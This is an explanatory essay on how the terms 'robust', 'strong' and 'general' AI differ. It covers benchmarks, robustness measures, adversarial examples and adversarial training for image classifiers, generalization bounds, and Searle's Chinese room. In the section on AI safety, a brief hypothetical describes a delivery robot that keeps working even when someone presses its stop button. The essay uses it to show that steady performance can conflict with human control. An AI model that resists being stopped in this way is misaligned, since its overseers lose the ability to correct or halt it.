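# What "robust", "strong" and "general" AI mean, and what happens when they are confused

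## What do "robust", "strong" and "general" each claim about an AI system?

Researchers, companies, lawmakers and journalists describe artificial intelligence (AI) as "robust", "strong" or "general", and each word means something different. A robust system keeps working when conditions change. A general system handles many kinds of task. "Strong" has two meanings. In philosophy, strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, while in popular usage it is AI that matches or beats people across many tasks. One of these words can apply to a system without the others applying, but it is easy to show that one applies and then talk as if another did.

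### Models, tasks and tests

The central part of an AI system is a model, a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or a photograph, and produces an output, such as an answer or a label. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that developers build around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

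Developers train a modern model on examples, called training data, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. For a language model, the training data is an enormous quantity of text. When the model makes a mistake on an example, the training procedure adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers inside the model, to improve its performance. Developers hope that the model will then generalise, meaning that it will do well on cases that were not in its training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, checked for this by searching the training data for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from its test, and found 17. GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, so it is very unlikely to have memorised most of the answers. Generalisation in this sense is different from generality because it does not require breadth.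 A program that can only add still generalises if it can add numbers that were not in its training data.

A task is a piece of work with a standard of success. In GPT-3's arithmetic test, only the exact answer counted. Accuracy is the share of attempts that meet the standard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. It points out that accuracy doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, or a formatting error from a deleted file.

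A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a well-known one with 57 tasks, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. The largest GPT-3 model beat random guessing by almost 20 percentage points on average, but its results were uneven across subjects. By late 2025 leading models scored over 90%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on such tests does not reliably predict performance in real use. Sometimes test questions have leaked into the training data and inflated the score, and many tests cover only a narrow set of tasks. A benchmark score is evidence about those tasks in that format, and any broader claim is an inference from it.

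### Four questions to ask of a system

The more kinds of task an AI system can do, the more general it is. Narrow AI does one task, such as playing chess, or a few very similar ones, while general-purpose AI does a variety. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, describes a scale with five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how diverse they are. Definitions of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) differ on how far up such a scale it begins.

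A system's level of performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed rating performance and generality separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the scheme's performance levels as "competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as virtuoso and narrow. Because the comparison is with skilled adults, a machine could beat most people at a task and still fall short of "competent". The median skilled translator, for example, is far better at translating than the median adult.

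A system's breadth and its level of performance can vary independently, but measuring breadth requires choosing a level first. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Morris and colleagues' definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". For example, if the threshold is half the answers right, GPT-3 can add two-digit and three-digit numbers (100% and 80%) but not four-digit ones (about 25%). If the threshold is a fifth, the same model can add four-digit numbers too.

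Robustness is how far a stated kind of performance holds up under a stated kind of change in conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) puts it as a plain question: how does performance change when someone rewords the request, alters the formatting, or when a tool that the system depends on fails? Rabanser and colleagues turn the question into a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, with a ceiling of 1.

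A system that gets 80% of tasks right as originally worded and 60% after rewording has a ratio of 0.75. A system that gets 10% right both times has a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how well a system performs overall, and a good ratio for rewording doesn't show what happens when a database goes down. Calling a system "robust" is incomplete without specifying what holds up and against what.

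Reliability, a closely related property, is how consistently a system succeeds when people use it repeatedly under ordinary conditions, with nothing changed between runs. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to cover robustness and several other properties. Their closest measure to the narrower sense is outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. Ten successes in ten runs give 1, and five in ten give 0. Ten failures in ten also give 1, because the score measures how predictable the outcome is, whether or not the agent succeeds.

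"Strong AI", as the philosopher John Searle used the term, is the claim that a system has a mind. He coined it for a view he argued against. Much of the technical literature treats ability and mind as separate matters. *Defining AI Agents* reports that one of Morris and colleagues' principles is that what a system can do matters more than how it does it. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey of the field, states that AGI is fundamentally different from strong AI. In popular use, "strong AI" is a claim about both the breadth and the level of a system's abilities, but not about whether it has a mind.

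### A calculator, a chess engine, an early language model and an adult

Science journalist George Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the level of intelligence as a dimension independent of generality. His examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but "barely articulate". The table adds a chess engine and an average adult, and also covers steadiness and mind.

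| | How many kinds of task? | How well? | How steadily when conditions change? | Is there a mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Very few, all arithmetic | Superhuman | Very steady | Rarely claimed |
| Chess engine (Leela Chess Zero) | One | Superhuman | Steady in most positions, with rare large errors | Rarely claimed |
| Early language model (GPT-3, 2020) | Many | Weak on many, good on a few | Unsteady | Disputed |
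| Average adult | Very many | Human level, by definition | Fairly steady, but tires and loses concentration | Yes |

The calculator gives the same answer to the same sum on the thousandth attempt, whatever the order of the sums before it. It can't answer if the question is typed in English, but people don't count this as unsteadiness, because "steady" here refers only to changes within the calculator's intended use.

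*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests the chess engine Leela directly by comparing its evaluations of positions that look different on the board but are equivalent as chess, and so should receive the same value. Leela's evaluations were usually consistent, but in a small number of cases they were far apart. A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times more than random sampling. Other checks found contradictions between its evaluations before and after a single move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move its estimate fell to zero.

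GPT-3 attempted many kinds of task, including sums, anagrams, news stories and sentences with invented words. "Weak" is a fair description of its average performance, but it did surprisingly well on some tasks. It scored 65% on analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, against 57% for the average applicant, but it got only 9–10% of five-digit sums right and could not reverse the letters of a word. "Barely articulate" is a little too harsh, at least for GPT-3, because people who tried to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

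In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues presented evidence that GPT-3 was unsteady. They gave a smaller version of the model four short reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", and asked it to label new ones. Reordering the same four examples could move its accuracy from 54%, close to guessing, to 93%. Using more examples did not reliably fix the problem, and it could persist in larger versions of the model.

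The adult's row rests mostly on everyday observation, since nobody gave the tests above to an average adult. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) scores AI systems on tests designed for people, using a well-educated adult as the standard. It found that AI systems at the time were narrower than such adults overall but far better at some specific tasks.

### Three kinds of conflation

Conflating two properties means treating them as one. This can happen when a word has several senses, when people mistake two words for synonyms, or when they take evidence for one property as evidence for the other, even if everyone uses the words correctly.

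*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) uses the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words that carry several meanings, and warns that papers which appear to discuss the same concept may mean different things. "Robust" seems to be one of these words. Rabanser and colleagues use it to mean that performance stays stable when conditions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when users try to make the system act harmfully. Suppose a hospital manager reads in a brochure that a chatbot is robust because its accuracy stays stable when questions are reworded, and then reads in a guideline that robust systems are safe with malicious users. Both statements may be true in their own sense of the word, but together they don't show that the chatbot is safe with malicious users. A chatbot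 that gives equally full instructions for making a poison no matter how the request is worded is robust in the brochure's sense but not in the guideline's.

"Human-level" sets a standard of performance, while "general" describes a range of tasks, so swapping one for the other changes the claim. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) objects that "AGI" and "human-level AI" are often treated as the same thing. It imagines a company that invites the public to try its new AI. A visitor asks the AI to multiply 317 by 913, and when it fails, its makers reply that it is human-level and that most people cannot do that either. This is a fair defence of the claim that the AI is human-level, but not of a claim that it can master any intellectual task. The paper concludes that humans are not general intelligences, which depends on a very demanding reading of "general", but the distinction between the two terms holds without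 that conclusion.

People who use these terms correctly can still mistake evidence of high performance for evidence of robustness. A program that wins nearly all its games has performed well against the opponents it met, but it may not cope with different ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites KataGo, a superhuman Go program that loses to opponents researchers trained specifically against it. These opponents lure it into serious blunders. Testing robustness means changing the conditions and measuring again, as the same paper does with six language models that judge chess positions. It rotates positions without pawns by 180 degrees, which should leave the evaluation unchanged because only pawns have a fixed direction of travel. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns' worth of each other in only 10.6% of the 500 pairs.

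## What does "robust" mean in technical research?

A claim that an AI system is robust has to specify what holds up, against what, and how much deviation is acceptable. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, looked for a single definition behind the word's many uses in machine learning. They note that it is missing from the indexes of three highly influential textbooks, and that most papers define it narrowly or not at all.

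Their own definition has four parts. The target is what should stay stable, usually a model's performance in use. The modifier is what changes, such as the source of the model's input images. The domain is the range of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance.

Freiesleben and Grote's running example is a model that detects COVID-19 from X-rays. Suppose it is right about 92% of images from the hospital that supplied its training data. A health service wants to use it with five types of X-ray machine and will accept a loss of three percentage points in accuracy. The model is right about at least 90% of images from four of the types, but only 85% from the fifth. It isn't robust in this domain, even if the fifth type is rare, because every change in the domain counts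 equally. If the service stops using the fifth type, the same model becomes robust.

The answer here is yes or no, whereas the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use is a matter of degree. Either way, someone has to choose the domain and the tolerance, and the right choice depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote observe that a model that supports clinical decisions needs a tighter tolerance than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Every model's performance drops in some conditions, so the domain can't include everything, and calling a model "robust" without stating a domain is literally false.

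The target can also be a model's explanations rather than its performance. Banks, for example, may use software that explains why a model refused a loan. Researchers have shown that they can manipulate several popular explanation methods into producing any explanation they like. A bank's model could therefore make stable decisions but have unstable explanations. A salesperson could truthfully call that model robust, meaning its decisions, while the customer was thinking of its explanations.

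### Robustness to deliberate attack

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen to make a system fail. It can differ from an ordinary input by a change too small for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how such a small change can have a large effect, starting with the simplest kind of model.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". The classifier has 1,000 weights, each either +0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker may change each input number by at most 0.01. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 0.01 from every number that has a positive weight and adds 0.01 to every number that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so all 1,000 lower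 it by 1.0. A picture of a cat that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the classifier labels it "dog".

In general, the score moves by

ε × average size of a weight × number of weights,

where ε (epsilon) is the largest change that the attacker may make to any one input. An image with more pixels gives the attacker more places to make the same tiny change. Random changes are much less harmful because they mostly cancel out. If the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each input, the score in this example would typically move by only about 0.03.

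Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of the original images. After they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range between black and white, it misclassified 99%, although people can read such images easily.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned resistance to these attacks into a goal for training:

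choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over examples (*x*, *y*), of the largest L(θ, *x*′, *y*) for any *x*′ within ε of *x*.

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the correct answer, and *x*′ is an altered version of the input in which each number has changed by at most ε. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the original inputs. In adversarial training, a program searches for the altered version of each training image that gives the highest loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that version. The search must be repeated after each adjustment, because the worst alteration for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones.

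Mądry and colleagues used this method to train a model to recognise handwritten digits. It was right more than 89% of the time against the strongest attacks in their tests. On CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs, a model trained the same way was right 46% of the time.

The definition is attractive partly because it guarantees that if the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed. But the guarantee covers only the allowed changes. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees may change many pixels by more than ε, so a model could meet the definition perfectly and still fail on a slightly tilted photograph.

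### Robustness to changed conditions

Conditions can change without an attacker. A distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that, in training, performed as well as certified ophthalmologists. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff took them in poor lighting.

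The relation between the input and the right answer can change too. Dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020, but they were less common with the variants of 2022, so a model trained on 2020 patients would have become less accurate. Sometimes using the model causes the shift. When a bank uses a model to score loan applicants, some applicants find out what raises their score, such as making small financial transactions, and start doing it. Applicants then no longer resemble the people in the training data.

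The simplest measure of robustness to distribution shift is the gap between a model's error in use and its error on new cases of the kind it trained on. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate this with two models:

| | Accuracy in familiar conditions | Accuracy in changed conditions | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
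| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

Model A is more robust because its accuracy drops less when conditions change. Model B still gives more right answers in both conditions, so it is the better choice for anyone who only wants right answers. A company that sells Model A as "the more robust model" would be telling the truth, but a customer could easily take this to mean that Model A works better when conditions change.

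The reverse mistake is common in research. Taori and colleagues found that papers typically claimed to have improved robustness when a model's accuracy in changed conditions had gone up, even though the model had often just become more accurate everywhere. Among 78 ordinary image models, accuracy on a standard test almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected version of the same test. They therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness:

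effective robustness = accuracy in changed conditions − the accuracy that the trend predicts.

For example, if ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 72% on the new one, Model A's effective robustness is three points. A model that follows the trend has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025) objects that researchers still mostly measure robustness through accuracy, without a theoretical justification, and proposes a separate measure. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen had already defined robustness independently of accuracy in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (2021). Their definition makes a program that gives the same answer to every input maximally robust, because no change to the input can change its answer. Freiesleben and Grote, by contrast, argue that asking about a model's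 robustness is only meaningful once it performs well in familiar conditions.

Tibo and colleagues' version is easier to measure, and they show how to use it to calculate a lower bound on accuracy after conditions change. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a change in conditions alters its answer in 5% of cases and the correct answer in 1%. Even if all of these changes turn right answers into wrong ones, the model is still right at least 90 − 5 − 1 = 84% of the time. The calculation needs the original accuracy as well as the stability, so users can't do it if a report gives only the stability.

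### "Robustness implies generalization"

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, apply the word "robust" to a learning algorithm, the procedure that turns training data into a model. They first divide all possible examples into K cells without looking at the training data. Examples in the same cell are usually similar. Given a training set S, an algorithm is (K, ε(S))-robust if the trained model's loss on each training example differs by at most ε(S) from its loss on any other example in the same cell.

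Here ε(S) limits how much the loss can change, whereas the ε in adversarial attacks limits how much the input can change.

Xu and Mannor proved that if an algorithm is robust in this sense, a model's average loss on its training data is a good guide to its average loss on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between the two is no more than

ε(S) + M × √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / *n*),

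where *n* is the number of training examples, M is the largest possible loss, and δ (delta) is the chance of being wrong that one is willing to accept.

Consider a program that is supposed to read handwritten digits but always answers "7". Let the loss be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and sort the examples into ten cells by their correct answer. The program is always right in the cell of 7s and always wrong in the other nine. The loss never varies within a cell, so ε(S) = 0. With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the rest of the formula comes to

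√((20 × 0.693 + 2 × 2.996) / 10,000) = √(19.85 / 10,000) ≈ 0.045.

If the program misreads 90% of its training digits, we can be 95% confident that it will misread between 85.5% and 94.5% of new ones. The theorem applies even though the program is useless for reading digits, because it shows only that the error rate on new cases is likely to be close to the rate in training. To perform well on new cases, a model also needs a low loss in training.

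The guarantee gets weaker as the number of cells grows. With K = 10,000 and everything else the same, the square root comes to about 1.18. The loss is always between 0 and 1, so two average losses can never differ by more than 1, and the formula gives no information. Bringing the figure back down to 0.045 would take about seven million training examples. 10,000 cells is not many. If an example consists of just 14 measurements, dividing each one into "high" and "low" gives 16,384 combinations, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels.

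Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, reduced this problem by counting only the cells that contain at least one training example. Most possible combinations of pixels look like static and never turn up in a collection of photographs. Suppose again that there are 10,000 cells and 10,000 training examples, but all the examples fall into ten cells. The paper's formula then gives about 0.30 plus ε(S), which is loose but informative. If the examples fall into 100 cells, the result is above 1 again.

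Another problem is that ε(S) depends on the worst cell, as Than, Phan and Vu (2024) point out in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*. For example, some people might write a smudged digit to mean 1, while others write one that looks the same to mean 7. Any classifier will get some of these digits right and others wrong. If we group the examples by appearance, the loss in that cell varies between 0 and 1, so ε(S) = 1 and the guarantee is empty. Than and colleagues prove that when classes overlap like this, even the best possible classifier has this problem, however we draw the cells.

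They solve this by averaging across cells, weighting each by how many training examples it contains. If all cells contain equally many examples, and one in a hundred is as bad as possible while the others are perfect, the term falls from 1 to 0.01. They also note that the implication runs only one way, since a model that does well on new cases need not come from a robust algorithm. Xu and Mannor did prove an equivalence, but for a weaker kind of robustness than the one defined above.

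The word "generalization" in Kawaguchi and colleagues' title could mislead readers who have come across "artificial general intelligence". It has its usual machine-learning sense here, which doesn't require a system to handle many kinds of task. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, a survey of the theory by Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), describes the aim as performing well on unseen data "drawn from the same underlying rule". The theorem assumes that the unseen data meets this condition. If a digit reader trained on scanned forms satisfies the theorem's conditions, the guarantee extends to more forms from the same source. It doesn't extend to digits on a dark street sign, which would be a distribution shift, or to different tasks such as reading letters, translating or playing chess.

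### Does one kind of robustness bring another?

Evidence from image models suggests that developers can't count on training with random noise to protect a model from deliberate attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit reader in several ways and attacked each version. With no special training, it misread 89.4% of the altered images. Training it on images with random noise hardly helped, even though the noise could change each pixel by as much as the attack did. It still misread 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on attacked images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

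Taori and colleagues asked the same question on a much larger scale, with 204 models and 213 test conditions. For the synthetic conditions, researchers had altered existing images by adding blur, fog or adversarial changes. The natural conditions used unmodified images from new sources. Eighty-six of the models had a special feature or training to make them robust. Robustness under synthetic conditions often brought little or no robustness under natural ones.

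Only training on larger and more varied collections of images helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One model trained on 11,000 image categories scored 2.1 percentage points above the trend. More data did not always help. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images, one scored 1.1 points above the trend and the other 0.23 points below it.

Adversarially trained models were a partial exception. Their resistance to tiny artificial changes carried over to the small natural differences between neighbouring frames of a video, and they scored on average 6.7 points above the trend on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But like Model A in the table, they started with lower accuracy and lost less of it. On the first set, adversarially trained versions of one standard model were still 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than the version without adversarial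 training.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which adversarial training unavoidably makes a model less accurate. A classifier must choose between two labels using one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue points to the right label 95% of the time. Each weak clue is barely better than chance, but together they point to the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker can change each clue slightly, which isn't enough to reverse the strong clue but is enough to make all the weak ones point to the wrong label.

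Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate when nobody is attacking. The strong clue is wrong in 5% of cases, and the classifier can be wrong in at most 1%, so it must get at least four-fifths of that 5% right. It can only do that by following the weak clues when they disagree with the strong one. Now the attacker reverses the weak clues in the other 95% of cases. The classifier can't distinguish these from the cases in which the strong clue is wrong, so it follows the weak clues at least four-fifths of the time and gets those cases wrong. It gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19% of all cases. A classifier that ignores the weak clues is right only 95% of the time, but that holds with or without the attacker.

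More training data wouldn't remove this trade-off, because it comes from the task itself. The proof doesn't show that every real task is like this one. In experiments with real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training made models more accurate on ordinary images when they had few training examples, particularly with handwritten digits, and less accurate when they had many. Tibo and colleagues cite other researchers who found the trade-off only when the attacks produced images unlike any in the data. They also report mixed results on whether robustness to attacks conflicts with robustness to distribution shift, and they attribute such disagreements mostly to different ideas of what robustness is. That seems plausible, given how much the results above depend on which changes the researchers allowed.

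These experiments used image classifiers from 2014 to 2020, and the effect sizes may not carry over to current systems. More recently, Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, found a limit that doesn't depend on the type of model. The paper's example is a digit reader that must be robust on every realistic image, so that no change smaller than some fixed ε can alter its answer. Imagine a
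clear picture of a 2 turning gradually into a clear picture of a 3, in steps smaller than ε. The reader answers "2" for the first picture, so it must also answer "2" for the second, then the third, and so on up to the clear 3. If such a path connects any two realistic images, the only reader that meets the requirement is one that gives every realistic image the same answer, like the program that always outputs "7".

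Hornischer also proves a broader result that doesn't need the assumption about paths. He considers two ways to avoid the problem. The first lets ε vary from image to image, so that a clear 2 must withstand larger changes than a borderline one, but he argues that this requirement is too weak. The second requires only that an answer probably survives a change, which he considers a promising start. The training goal of Mądry and colleagues avoids the problem because it minimises an average, which can be low even if the model fails on some borderline images. But a company that promised robustness to every change below a fixed size, on every realistic image, would often be promising something impossible.

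### The wider sense in AI safety

Other uses of "robust" are broader. Laws and standards have their own definitions, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes breadth of ability in what he calls "robust AI". In AI safety, the word can cover most of what makes a system safe to use. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published in 2015, divides robustness research into four areas: verification, validity, security and control.

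The makers of a delivery robot might specify that it must never travel faster than six kilometres an hour. Verification means showing that the robot meets this specification. Validity means that meeting the specification is enough to get the behaviour people want. A robot that never breaks the speed limit could still park across a wheelchair ramp. Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the robot, and control means that people can still correct or stop it once it is operating.

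Thomas Dietterich's *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is similarly broad. Dietterich, a computer scientist, wants AI systems to withstand mistakes by their users, cyberattacks, badly specified goals, and errors in their models of the world. He also wants them to cope with "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world that their models leave out.

Parts of this wider sense overlap with the formal definitions. Adversarial robustness contributes to security, and an unknown unknown may show up as a distribution shift. But a badly specified goal is a different kind of problem, because a system can pursue the wrong goal steadily in all conditions. Control can even conflict with steady performance. If the delivery robot keeps making its deliveries whatever happens, even when somebody presses the stop button, its performance is robust in Freiesleben and Grote's sense, but the robot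 is not robust in the sense that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark use.

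## What does "strong AI" mean?

The senses of "strong AI" have less in common than those of "robust", because the original is about minds and most later ones are about ability.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) introduced the phrase "strong AI" and its opposite, "weak AI". Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. For example, a psychologist with a theory of how people remember stories could write a program that follows the theory, then check whether the program makes the same mistakes as people. Strong AI adds the claims that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them. Searle argued against both of these claims but had no objection to weak AI.

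In this usage, weak and strong AI are views about computers rather than kinds of computer. Two researchers could agree about everything a program can do and still disagree about whether it understands anything.

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. People can tell that he didn't eat it, even though the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained general information about restaurants. David Cole's *The Chinese Room Argument*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that Schank's programs could respond to only a few questions about what happened in a restaurant. So the system at the centre of Searle's paper on strong AI was extremely narrow. Supporters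 of strong AI claimed that it understood stories, not that it matched people across many tasks.

### The Chinese room

To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits alone in a locked room while people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the symbols look to him like meaningless squiggles. The people also give him rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which ones to pass back. He doesn't know that they call the first batch a script (the background information), the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the symbols he returns "answers" and the rules "the program".

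With practice, he follows the rules so well that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. The people also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those equally well. He understands the English stories but has no idea that the Chinese ones are about hamburgers. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand the Chinese stories either.

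The Stanford entry condenses the argument into three lines, which come to this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

Searle thinks the second line holds for any program. A program works on the shapes of symbols (syntax), but understanding depends on what they mean (semantics). With a better program, he would have more rules about shapes, but he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant.

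Searle argued that running a program could never be enough by itself for thinking. He accepted that machines can think, because he considered the brain to be a machine that does, and he allowed that people might one day build another out of different materials. He compared the question of whether other materials could work to whether something chemically different from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which only research can answer.

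### Ability without a mind, and a mind without much ability

The man in the room gives perfect answers, so better performance would not change Searle's verdict. Searle applied the same reasoning to a robot that behaves indistinguishably from a person and has a computer in its head simulating every synapse of a human brain. He agreed that people who knew nothing more about this robot would find it irresistible to believe that it had a mind. But he thought they would stop believing this if they opened it up and found a man inside, shuffling symbols according to a rulebook, even though the robot's behaviour had not changed. Some of the symbols would come from the robot's camera and others would move its legs, but the man would not know this. On Searle's view, a machine could match every human performance without understanding anything.

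A computer could also have mental states without human-level ability. Searle found it natural to credit dogs and monkeys with mental states, though a dog can't answer questions about restaurants. If a program gave a computer the mind of a dog, the first claim of strong AI would be true in Searle's sense, but the computer would be far below human-level ability.

### Would the right organisation bring understanding?

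Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but deny that this settles the matter. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

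Cole and the philosopher Ned Block think that memorising the rules would produce something more like two people in one head. Cole writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the people outside could ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", and the answers wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone is giving those answers, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that this other person is ignorant of it too. Searle had already objected that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. He added that by that standard his stomach might count as a mind, because it can also be described as processing information.

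Another reply is to give the computer a body. People learn what a hamburger is by seeing and eating one, so perhaps a robot with cameras and arms could connect the word to the thing. Searle answered that the cameras would only send the man in the room more symbols.

Many of these replies rest on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a pain because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. Similarly, anything that holds a door open is a doorstop, whether it is a brick or a shoe. If functionalism is right, a computer with the right organisation would have a mind. In 1978 Block tested this with a thought experiment in which everyone in China has a telephone and a list of numbers to call, and the pattern of calls copies the firing of neurons in a brain that is in pain. It seems hard to believe that the country would feel pain. Cole reversed the example by imagining that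 each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it just as hard to believe that together they produce someone who understands English, even though they do.

Functionalism links mind to ability only loosely, because two programs could give the same answers while working very differently inside. According to the Stanford entry, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil linked them more closely in 2002, holding that a system that appears able to understand Chinese must actually understand it. If so, a machine that could do everything people do with language would also understand it.

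The thought experiment makes a good case that the man doesn't learn Chinese by following the rules. Neither it nor the replies settle whether anything else in the room understands Chinese, but people can keep the two senses of "strong AI" apart without answering that question. Even if Kurzweil is right, he infers understanding from ability, so a person who has only measured a system's ability still needs his argument to conclude that it understands.

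### How the phrase came to mean ability

Claims about ability and claims about minds were closely linked from the start. In a lecture published in 1976, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a symbol-manipulating system has everything it needs for "general intelligent action". Their claim is about ability, but an article from BBVA OpenMind, a Spanish bank's science website, discusses it under the heading "Weak AI Versus Strong AI".

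AI researchers also had little use for Searle's distinction. Technology Decisions' *The strong and the weak* quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's remark in their 2003 textbook that researchers take weak AI for granted and "don't care about the strong AI hypothesis". The textbook still used "strong AI" for the claim that machines really think. Perhaps the phrase was easier to reuse because few engineers needed it in that sense, but this is a guess.

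"Weak AI" also changed meaning. For Searle, it was a way of using computers in research. In the *Technology Decisions* article, it is the belief that a machine can never have a mind and can only act as if it did. In most of the later examples below, it is a machine that does one kind of task.

*Scientists in silico?* (2017) shows the change in a single paragraph. It quotes Searle's definition of strong AI, but explains "strong" as "general-purpose" and describes weak AI as a program with a restricted job, such as sorting pictures into cars, flowers and cats. It says a strong AI could do the same job while thinking that it is more of a dog person than a cat person. The paper therefore gives strong AI both a wide range of abilities and an inner life, and attributes both ideas to Searle.

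Two years later, *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described strong AI, or AGI, as involving "mimicry of human-like performance across all cognitive domains". Searle argued that mimicry isn't enough for understanding, so a perfect mimic that understood nothing would be strong AI by the 2019 description but a counterexample to strong AI as he defined it.

Even writers who object to careless language about AI use the terms this way. *The Language Labyrinth* (2023), a critique of AI terminology, treats "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as synonyms. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) pairs "narrow" with "weak", and contrasts them with a general AI that combines multiple tasks at about the average human level. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) describes AGI, "sometimes called strong AI", as something that is supposed to have creativity, motivation,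 consciousness and emotions as well as abstract thought.

Some philosophers still use the older sense. *Philosophy of AI*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, defines strong AI in Searle's words. These examples show that both usages exist, but not how common each one is.

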